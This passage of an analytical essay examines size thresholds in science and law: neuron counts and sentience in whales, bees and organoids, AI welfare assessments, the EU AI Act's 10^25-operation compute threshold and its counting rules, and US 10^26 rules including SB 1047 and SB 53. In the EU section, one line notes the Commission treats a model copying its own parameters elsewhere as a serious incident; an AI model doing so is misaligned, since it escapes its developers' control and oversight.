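Neuron counts for whales vary even more with the counting method. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons as a human in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex. The researchers counted cells in small samples and scaled up. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) instead dissolved half a brain into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei.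 They estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, where the older method had given 12.8 billion, and concluded that the earlier whale counts were gross overestimates.

The team may well be right, but it examined only one whale. It also includes Herculano-Houzel, who has long argued that cortical neuron counts predict mental ability. The pilot whale figure would badly undermine that view. For now, estimates of a whale's moral weight based on neuron counts could differ fourfold depending on the laboratory method.

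Even the number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced the well-known figure of 86 billion to four men's brains and calculated that the average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five older women, using the same method, gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference.

### Honeybees and organoids

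A honeybee has about a million neurons, fewer than the largest organoids, yet its behaviour gives more reason to suspect sentience. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues taught honeybees that one mixture of smells meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine. They shook some of the bees for a minute, as a predator attacking the hive might, and then offered all of them mixtures in between. The shaken bees were more likely to react as if quinine was coming, much as anxious people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous signs.

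Bumblebees, close relatives of honeybees, also seem to weigh harm against reward. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2022 that bumblebees avoided uncomfortably hot feeders when cooler ones offered equally good sugar water, but used the hot ones more when they held sweeter sugar water. A simple reflex would not adjust in this way. Neither experiment proves that bees feel anything, since an unfeeling system could also make pessimistic guesses or accept heat for sweeter food. But the results are evidence of feeling, and organoids have produced nothing similar.

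Birch argues that small size is no reason to dismiss the possibility of sentience in organoids, because bees are about as small and deserve to be taken seriously. The comparison cannot show that organoids are sentient, because a bee's neurons form an organised brain that combines information from its senses and guides a body, and an organoid's mostly do not. Judging by neuron count alone would ignore this difference and make an organoid with two million neurons a better candidate for sentience than a bee.

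### Why more neurons need not mean more feeling

Shriver mainly argues that what neurons do matters more than how many there are. Someone could replace one direct connection in a simple circuit of eight neurons with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The circuit would then have 62.5 percent more neurons but respond to every input exactly as before. It is hard to believe that its capacity for feeling would also grow by 62.5 percent.

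The same neuron could be part of a circuit for pain, for pleasure or for something neutral, so we cannot infer from an added neuron which kind of experience, if any, will increase.

In human brains, there is no general pattern in which more tissue means more pain. People with chronic pain often have smaller volumes in brain regions associated with pain, but other studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in some regions. Shriver describes a 2013 study in which a computer program detected from brain scans, with more than 90 percent accuracy, whether someone was in physical pain. The program relied on some areas becoming more active and others less active, not on total activity.

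Shriver grants that some minimum number of neurons is necessary. An animal in pain probably has to represent where on its body the damage is, register how bad it is and change its behaviour, all of which takes neurons. But if those abilities are what matter, researchers could look for them directly.

The best reply to Shriver's example of a chain of useless neurons is that such a chain would rarely survive in a real animal. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, growing brains remove redundant connections and cells, and natural selection tends to eliminate waste. More neurons will therefore usually mean more processing, which might bring richer experience. Researchers also have not tested most species for the relevant abilities, so a rough neuron count may be the only information available.

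This reply works fairly well for animals. It justifies using neuron counts as one clue among several, and Rethink Priorities likewise concludes that counts should not be the sole measure but "cannot be dismissed entirely". The reply does not apply well to organoids or AI models, because evolution has not shaped either as a whole. An organoid can contain a million neurons that do nothing useful together, and a company chooses the size of its model partly by what it can afford.

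### What theories of consciousness look for

The main scientific theories associate consciousness with particular kinds of organisation, and none of the theories in the table sets a minimum number of neurons.

| Theory | What it looks for | What this implies about size |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Specialised systems that share information through a common channel | Enough parts for several systems and the channel |
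| Recurrent processing | Feedback from later stages of perception to earlier ones | Enough parts for a loop |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | A mechanism that judges whether the brain's own perceptions are reliable | Enough parts for perception and a monitor |
| Midbrain theories | A central structure that integrates information about the body and its surroundings | Possibly no more than an insect brain |
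| Integrated information | Parts that affect one another as a unified whole | Almost no minimum |

Global workspace theory illustrates why size alone is a poor guide to consciousness. Suppose one brain region recognises a snake. On this theory, the person becomes conscious of the snake when that information reaches many other systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. A much larger brain whose regions never shared information would not be conscious of it.

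In 2007, Michael Herzog and colleagues argued that a network of only a handful of neurons could meet many theories' conditions for consciousness. Either these tiny networks are conscious, which few people believe, or the theories leave something out. The missing condition may involve scale, in which case some minimum size would matter. But nobody knows what that minimum would be, and it would presumably apply to a certain kind of organisation rather than to neurons in general.

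### Birch's precautionary approach

Birch sorts the scientific views on sentience into five positions so that people can act before the theories agree. On the narrowest, sentience needs brain mechanisms found only in primates. On the widest, the midbrain is enough, and so are parts of an insect's brain that do a similar job. Birch thinks scientists should treat all five as realistic possibilities, whichever they prefer.

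Birch's term "sentience candidate" can apply to any being, not just an organoid. To qualify, a being must have a realistic possibility of sentience, and the evidence must be detailed enough to help policymakers identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. It is reckless or negligent to expose a sentience candidate to a risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Those precautions still have to be decided, and they need not include a ban, since most animals used in research already qualify.

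Birch's threshold works like a review threshold, except that a judgement about evidence triggers it instead of a number. Size has no independent role in that judgement. Bees qualify with a million neurons, whereas a detached human cerebellum with 69 billion would not, because no credible theory locates sentience there. Birch's marker for organoids, a working brainstem, applies regardless of the organoid's size.

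The weak point of Birch's rule is deciding which theories are credible. Birch sets aside the full version of integrated information theory, under which even a kidney organoid might have some form of consciousness, as too speculative to guide policy. Many neuroscientists would agree, and more than 100 researchers signed a letter in 2023 calling the theory pseudoscience. But its supporters include prominent scientists, who could reasonably object that the list of realistic possibilities leaves out their view. Birch accepts that calling something a sentience candidate involves a value judgement. Making that judgement openly seems better than leaving it implicit in a neuron count, though it makes the rule harder to apply consistently.

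### Parameters and synapses

Birch's five positions are about brains and leave open whether software could be sentient. Even if it could, there would be no simple way to put AI models and animals on the same scale of size.

People often compare a model's parameters with a brain's synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other, because both affect how strongly one unit influences another. However, a parameter is one stored number, while a synapse is a living structure whose effect depends on its recent activity, the timing of signals and the surrounding chemistry.

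The result also depends heavily on which units are compared. A model with 100 billion parameters has slightly more parameters than a human brain has neurons, but only a thousandth as many as the brain has synapses, which are commonly estimated at 100 trillion. With ψ set to 1, the neuron formula would put the model slightly above a human if parameters are compared with neurons, and at 0.1 percent of a human if they are compared with synapses.

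Converting between neurons and parameters does not help much. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed networks five to eight layers deep to do it accurately. One biological neuron may therefore correspond to a large number of parameters, but that number would depend on the type of neuron and the accuracy required.

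It is also unclear what counts as one AI system. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same parameters. Moral status, if the model had any, might belong to the stored parameters, to each running copy or to each conversation, and the parameter count would be the same in every case.

Training compute is an even worse measure of what a model is like, because training a model on twice as much text doubles the compute without adding parameters or changing how they are connected.

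Scaling up a model does not necessarily add the features that matter in theories of consciousness. Most language models use a design called a transformer, in which information passes through the layers in one direction as the model produces each word or part of a word. The output then becomes part of the next input. Researchers disagree about whether this loop is the kind that recurrent processing theory requires, and adding more layers would not settle the question.

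### What starts a welfare review for AI

No law appears to require a welfare review for models above a certain size. The EU and American rules based on training compute address danger to people. Lawmakers who have considered whether AI has moral or legal status have mostly tried to rule it out, regardless of a system's size. A 2024 Utah law prevents government bodies from granting AI legal personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare all AI systems non-sentient.

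The best-known proposals do not rely on size either. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, so the trigger is the researchers' purpose and knowledge. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators from theories of consciousness. These include feedback, a global workspace and a model of the system's own attention, but not the number of parameters. They judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

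*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, recommended that AI companies assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate moral concern. Anthropic partly did this in May 2025, when it included a welfare assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document describing the model's tests and risks. Researchers examined which tasks the model preferred, when it chose to end conversations and what happened when two copies talked to each other. Anthropic did not claim the results showed sentience.

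Anthropic carried out the assessment for the release of a new model, and it announced no number of parameters or operations that would require one. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-tier model, also included a welfare assessment. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the parameters of every model it has released publicly, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. These steps are triggered by release and retirement, regardless of the model's size.

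A model's release is an easy trigger to check, but it comes only after training has finished, and it misses any model that a company keeps for its own use. A compute threshold could start a review earlier. A regulator can test whether models above the threshold are more capable, but it has no comparable way to test whether they are more likely to be sentient.

As with organoids, a better early trigger would be a deliberate design decision, such as adding a global workspace or training a system to have something like pain, provided developers had to disclose it. Behaviour is a less reliable trigger, because language models learn from human writing about feelings and can imitate it whether or not they feel anything. Birch calls this the gaming problem in *The Edge of Sentience*. It makes a model's statements much weaker evidence of feeling than a bee's willingness to put up with heat for a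 sweeter sugar solution.

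## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's compute threshold is part of its AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and calls such a company a "provider".

All providers of general-purpose models must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have much heavier duties, and these models are usually identified by their training compute.

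### From a presumption to duties

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total has such capabilities. The standard is relative, so a model that was among the best in 2023 may be far behind the best in 2026 without having changed.

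Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. Providers usually know in advance, because they reserve chips long before they use them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

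A company planning a run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations would send the Commission that figure, to two significant digits, and explain how it calculated it. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^24 would not have to notify the Commission, but it would have to keep counting, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main run as part of the same model's life. If the company later used 3 × 10^24 operations to improve the model, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and the two-week notification period would start, even if customers had been using the model for months.

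The provider must evaluate the model, have people attack it to find weaknesses, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and guard it against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission counts both the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters elsewhere as serious incidents.

Open-source developers also lose exemptions once their model has systemic risk. Below the threshold, a company that releases its model under a free licence and publishes the parameters is exempt from keeping most of the technical documentation and, if it is outside the EU, from appointing a representative there.

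Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, with Meta the notable exception, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

### Contesting the presumption

When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and might submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and details of the model's design and data. The Commission then decides whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far it exceeds 10^25 operations.

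A company cannot avoid classification by pointing to safety measures, such as a promise to block dangerous requests, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a risk that still exists. This seems right, since safeguards can fail or be removed, and classification is meant to make somebody check them.

The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

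The procedure provides the second check that a crude filter needs, because it can clear models that exceed the threshold but turn out to be ordinary. The Act describes success as exceptional, but it will become more common as the best models improve. A company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations today could often show quite easily that better models exist. If dozens of companies do so, the Commission will have to read dozens of files on models that a higher threshold would have excluded.

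Article 52 lets a provider present its arguments "with its notification", but it has no equivalent procedure for a model that was at the frontier when the provider notified and has since been overtaken. Unless the Commission finds another legal route, such a model keeps its extra duties until the threshold changes.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also classify a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

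- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- the model's reach among businesses
- the number of registered end users.

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular product can easily meet this threshold, but meeting it does not alone determine the model's classification, because the Commission must weigh it with the other criteria.

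The list mixes measures of size with measures closer to harm. The first three items largely overlap with the compute threshold, so the case for designating a smaller model would probably rest on the last four. According to recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, designation complements the threshold by covering models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

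A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Its duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. If a company fails to notify the Commission that its model passed 10^25 operations, the Commission can still designate the model, but the duties date back to when the model passed the threshold, and the company may have to pay a fine.

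In principle, designation fixes the main weakness of a size threshold, which is that nobody reviews the cases below it. But the Commission has to find these smaller models and gather the evidence itself, whereas companies must report their own models above 10^25 operations. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation by December 2026.

### The lower figure of 10^23

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which gives a small company little idea of whether the law covers it. The European Commission added a numerical threshold in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

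The Commission chose 10^23 operations because training a model with a billion parameters, a size that the Act mentions in another recital, takes roughly that many. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a public consultation. Some of the models it had based the original proposal on came from academic groups and research charities, and it decided that these were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

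The Commission's own examples show that its new threshold of 10^23 operations corresponds only loosely to parameter count. It estimated the compute used to train eight models with "approximately one billion parameters". One with 3.8 billion parameters came to 7.5 × 10^22 operations, below the threshold, while one with 600 million came to 1.3 × 10^23, above it, because it had trained on about eleven times as much text.

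The 10^23 threshold is only a guide, so its imprecision matters less. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech or only play chess is outside the rules, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 that could do a wide range of tasks would be inside them. At 10^25, by contrast, a provider has to notify before arguing its case.

### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, a provider should generally count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table gives the European Commission's main examples.

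| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can download |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| Training of the existing model, if the developer started from one | Failed experiments that taught only the staff something |

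If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed the other 90 to make the selection. Some in the industry wanted the Commission to exclude all synthetic data, since developers generate a lot of text that never reaches the final training set. Counting discarded data is reasonable when it was used to select the training data, and the Commission does exclude failed experiments whose results the developer throws away. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish these two cases.

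The most consequential exclusion is for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company has a model with 200 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. It uses this model to write 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the writing costs:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

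The company then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The small model's total is 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold, although it has learned from a model at five times the threshold.

There are good practical reasons for the exclusion. A developer that trains a model to imitate another company's may not know how much compute went into the original, and counting the larger model's training would put even a tiny imitation above the threshold. But the total can then leave out much of the computation that made a model good.

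### Modifying another company's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, and the Act does not specify when this makes them responsible for the result. The Commission set a relative threshold, under which a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Treating every modifier as a provider would have made thousands of small firms subject to the rules for providers.

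The European Commission made the rule relative because the same change costs more on a larger model. For dense language models, the arithmetic is simple. If the original model has P parameters and trained on D tokens, and the modifying firm trains it on another M tokens, the ratio is:

6PM ÷ 6PD = M ÷ D

The number of parameters cancels out, so to qualify, the firm has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion additional tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer. The Commission concedes that few modifications may qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

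A firm often can't find out how much compute the original model used. If it can't reasonably estimate the amount either, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

An original model that used 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold and therefore counts as having systemic risk, while one that used 9 × 10^24 does not.

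| Original model | Firm's limit | Firm uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25, known to the firm | 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | The firm is not a provider |
| 3 × 10^25, known to the firm | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | The firm is a provider and must notify |
| 3 × 10^25, unknown to the firm | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | The firm is a provider and must notify |
| 9 × 10^24, known to the firm | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | The firm is a provider and must notify, because the total is 1.3 × 10^25 |
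| 9 × 10^24, known to the firm | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | The firm is not a provider, although the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |

In the first and third rows the firm does the same work on the same model, but it becomes a provider only in the third. Any model that the presumption covers used more than 10^25 operations, so a third of its true total is always more than the fallback figure. A firm that doesn't know the total is therefore under the stricter rule, which gives it a reason to ask the original developer. If the developer keeps the total secret, the firm can end up with duties it would not otherwise have.

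In the last row, the modified model is above 10^25 operations, but the original developer never trained it that far, and the firm that did is not its provider under the one-third rule. On a plain reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission calls the rule "indicative", so if it learned of the model, it could still decide that the firm is responsible, and it could presumably designate the model.

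A firm that modifies a model without systemic risk and becomes its provider only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the model has systemic risk, the firm takes on all the extra duties that apply to such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

Compute is a rather indirect measure of whether a model has become a new one. A firm could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute, or train it on trillions of tokens of Norwegian without making it any more dangerous. In one of the studies written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, outside researchers propose looking at changes in the model's behaviour instead. That would come closer to what matters, but a firm could not know before modifying a model whether the result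 would count as new.

### Where the number came from

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short history of the law, records that Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on these models. They were still working on their positions when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

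Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of large general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed this and argued for codes of conduct instead, partly out of concern for European developers. The compromise reached in December 2023 set light duties for every general-purpose model and heavy ones for the most powerful, so it needed a way to identify the most powerful models.

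The Commission explained at the time that 10^25 would cover the most advanced models then known, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the negotiators had set the threshold at the nearest power of ten below it. The Commission's other reason was that nobody yet understood well enough what models above this level could do.

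No test had shown that models became dangerous at 10^25 operations, and the number would have been different if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on five times as much compute. The threshold was a way to single out a few companies without naming them in a law. It worked well, since the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still put the number of companies making these models at "a handful".

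The same document presents 10^25 as an initial value. It says the set of models with systemic risk may change because the best models improve and society may adapt to them.

### How many models are above it

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were trained with over 10^25 operations. Developers had announced about two a month during 2024. If that pace merely continued, there would be about 65 by December 2026.

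The true number is probably higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the total at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Reaching that range from 65 would take between 1.5 and 10 new models a month.

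All these figures are uncertain because most large developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI starts with companies that have enough chips to train a model above the threshold, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, and looks at each of their recent large models. To find others, it searches benchmark results for models that do at least as well as the weakest model known to be above the threshold, such as the original GPT-4. This search becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute.

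Epoch AI's count also covers the whole world, whereas the Act applies only to models on the EU market. The European Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a service it provides to others, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company uses only for its own research seems to be outside the rules.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. An official list would be a better source than any outside estimate, at least for models whose developers have notified the Commission.

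### Whether to move the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but leaves it largely up to the Commission to judge when that is. The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a rule that it adopts itself. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. This procedure is much quicker than changing the 14-day limit on embryo research, which would take an Act of the British Parliament.

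The Act gives two examples of developments that might call for changing the threshold: more efficient hardware and better algorithms. More efficient hardware lets developers run more operations for the same money, so more of them will pass 10^25, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering models with a certain level of capability.

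The text of the law supports raising the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission has said that it does not read this as a fixed level. By that definition, most models now above 10^25 operations either lack high-impact capabilities or soon will. The original reason for caution has also weakened, because researchers have studied models of GPT-4's size for more than three years and know a good deal about what they can do.

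The argument against letting the threshold follow the largest models is that a model does not become less dangerous just because better ones exist. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen in 2025 can still do so in 2028, when it is far behind the best. It stops being a concern only if the world has become better protected, for example because laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. The Commission's remark about society adapting covers this possibility, but a threshold that simply follows the largest models would assume adaptation without checking for it.

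I think this is a flaw in the definition more than in the number, and it is hard to fix by raising or lowering the number.

Bertuzzi's April article describes the current threshold as outdated and reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. One practical argument for raising the threshold is that each additional model takes up the time of a small staff. Another is that the threshold falls on the wrong companies. When it was set, a training run of 10^25 operations indicated a very large developer. As the price of computation falls, the threshold will also cover smaller developers, which can less easily afford a compliance department.

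Lawmakers originally designed the Act around what an AI system does in a particular setting, whatever the technology. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre that studies regulation, argues that adding "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" for models was a significant departure from this approach. Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would not address that objection.

The main argument for leaving the threshold alone is legal stability. Companies plan large training runs many months ahead and need to know which duties will apply to the resulting model. Changing the threshold would also have side effects. For example, the fallback figure for firms that modify someone else's model is a third of the threshold, so raising the threshold tenfold would raise that figure to 3.3 × 10^25 operations.

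Predictability is a stronger argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it. Lowering it could put a company in breach of duties it had not planned for, while raising it would only waste some of the money a company had spent preparing. Predictability is therefore a good reason to announce changes early and make them rarely, but a weak reason never to raise the threshold.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, as suggested in the forecast of model counts, would avoid repeated revision. If the rule covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, about 14 to 16 new models would qualify each year from 2025 to 2028, according to the forecast, while the total above a fixed 10^25 would grow at an increasing rate. But under a relative threshold, a company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they usually keep secret. The Commission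 could solve this by publishing a figure once a year.

The EU could also keep 10^25 as the threshold for notification and tie the heavier duties to a higher threshold or to tests. The Commission would still hear about a wide range of models, and notification would take developers little work. The Act currently ties notification and the heavier duties to the same classification, so separating them would probably require new legislation.

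### The search for better measures

The JRC has been gathering evidence on what to measure. In October 2025 it published six studies by outside researchers as part of a *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In the study on training compute, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two usual ways of estimating it and discuss how complex designs make both harder. They also examine how a regulator could verify the figure a company declares or detect an undeclared training run.

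For the present rule, verifying how much computation developers used matters more than the exact position of the threshold. Models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations are very similar, so a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. Missing a developer that used 10^26 operations and told nobody would be much more serious, and changing the threshold would not help to find that developer.

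Other studies in the series look at benchmarks and ways to identify high-impact capabilities directly. One proposes reach, the number of people who use a model, as an indicator of systemic risk. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes it as a framework for identifying systems that could influence society on a large scale. Reach is a good indicator of harms that grow with the number of users, such as a bias that affects millions of job applications. It is a poor indicator of disasters that a single user may be able to cause, for example with a model that is good at designing pathogens. Regulators also can't measure reach until after a model is released.

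The European Commission (2025) says these studies informed its guidelines, but none of them has changed the threshold. Lawmakers also left it at 10^25 in July 2026, when the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act. As of December 2026, no delegated act appears to have changed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including most of the roughly 30 that Epoch AI had counted by then, have until August 2027 to comply.

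The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start by talking with developers. It had already been holding what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with the leading ones, and it plans to use its formal powers where those dialogues are not enough.

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Providers of models classified as having systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. There is no public sign that anyone contested the classification, and no reported fine, order or court case has depended on whether a model was above 10^25 operations.

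The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could help uncover undeclared training runs, since a company's own engineers are most likely to know that it has passed the threshold without giving notice.

The office's capacity is limited, however. Bertuzzi, in an article on the start of enforcement, notes that the Commission has to compete with AI companies for experts, and quotes the German MEP Axel Voss on the office's "lack of capacities". By October the Commission was facing criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). With few staff and a growing number of models above the threshold, the office will have to choose which ones to examine closely. That choice now matters more than the threshold, and the Act sets no numerical criterion for making it.

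## The United States threshold of 10^26 operations

American rules mostly use 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The number first appeared in an executive order by President Joe Biden in October 2023, a few weeks before European negotiators settled on 10^25. Donald Trump revoked the order, but two states have since put the number into law, and several bills in Congress include it.

### The executive order of 2023

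*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general model that could seriously threaten security or public health, to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Secretary defined which models the requirement should cover, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both were review thresholds, because a company that had reported could proceed.

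The order did not explain either number. No known model had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as many. The White House was therefore preparing for the next generation of models, whereas the EU's negotiators set their threshold to cover the best existing ones.

Biological sequence data are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The threshold for models trained on them is probably lower because these models are much smaller than chatbots, and one could help somebody design a more dangerous virus without being good at anything else. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, used about 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That is more than ten times the biological threshold but about 1 percent of the general one, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed it. Lowering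 the general threshold to 10^23 would have covered language models with only about a billion parameters.

ESM3 also shows that a count of operations is a poor measure of danger. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences from viruses and toxins from the training data for the version it released publicly. This probably made the model less useful for designing pathogens, but such filtering barely affects the amount of computation used in training.

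Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A few months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was probably the first known model above 10^26, so the general threshold ended before anyone could see how well it worked. Evo 2, a DNA model trained with about 2 × 10^24 operations, came out the same month, and its developers had no federal duty to report it.

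### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature passed a much stricter rule, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

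The cost test changes where the threshold lies. If p is the price of one operation in dollars, the smallest run that the bill would have covered is:

T = the larger of 10^26 and (100 million ÷ p)

Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations gives a T of about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price then halved, T would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. Falling prices would therefore have kept removing models from the bill's scope, even though a lower price does not make a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations any safer. The advantage of the cost criterion is that a developer with a modest budget would never have had to comply.

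Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that a threshold of 10^26 misses models like ESM3, but that is a reason to add a rule for specialised models, as Biden's order had done. His veto left both large and small models without a rule. Exactly a year later, he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold and no lower figure for specialised models. The new law is less burdensome because it relies mainly on disclosure, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB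 1047 as the stricter version. This makes the new law easier to defend, since a crude measure is a better basis for requiring disclosure than for prohibiting release.

### The laws in California and New York

The new California law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines three terms:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes.
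- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, using or intending to use that much computing power.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and be adaptable to many tasks. The law would therefore probably not apply to a model that can only design proteins, however much computation the model used.

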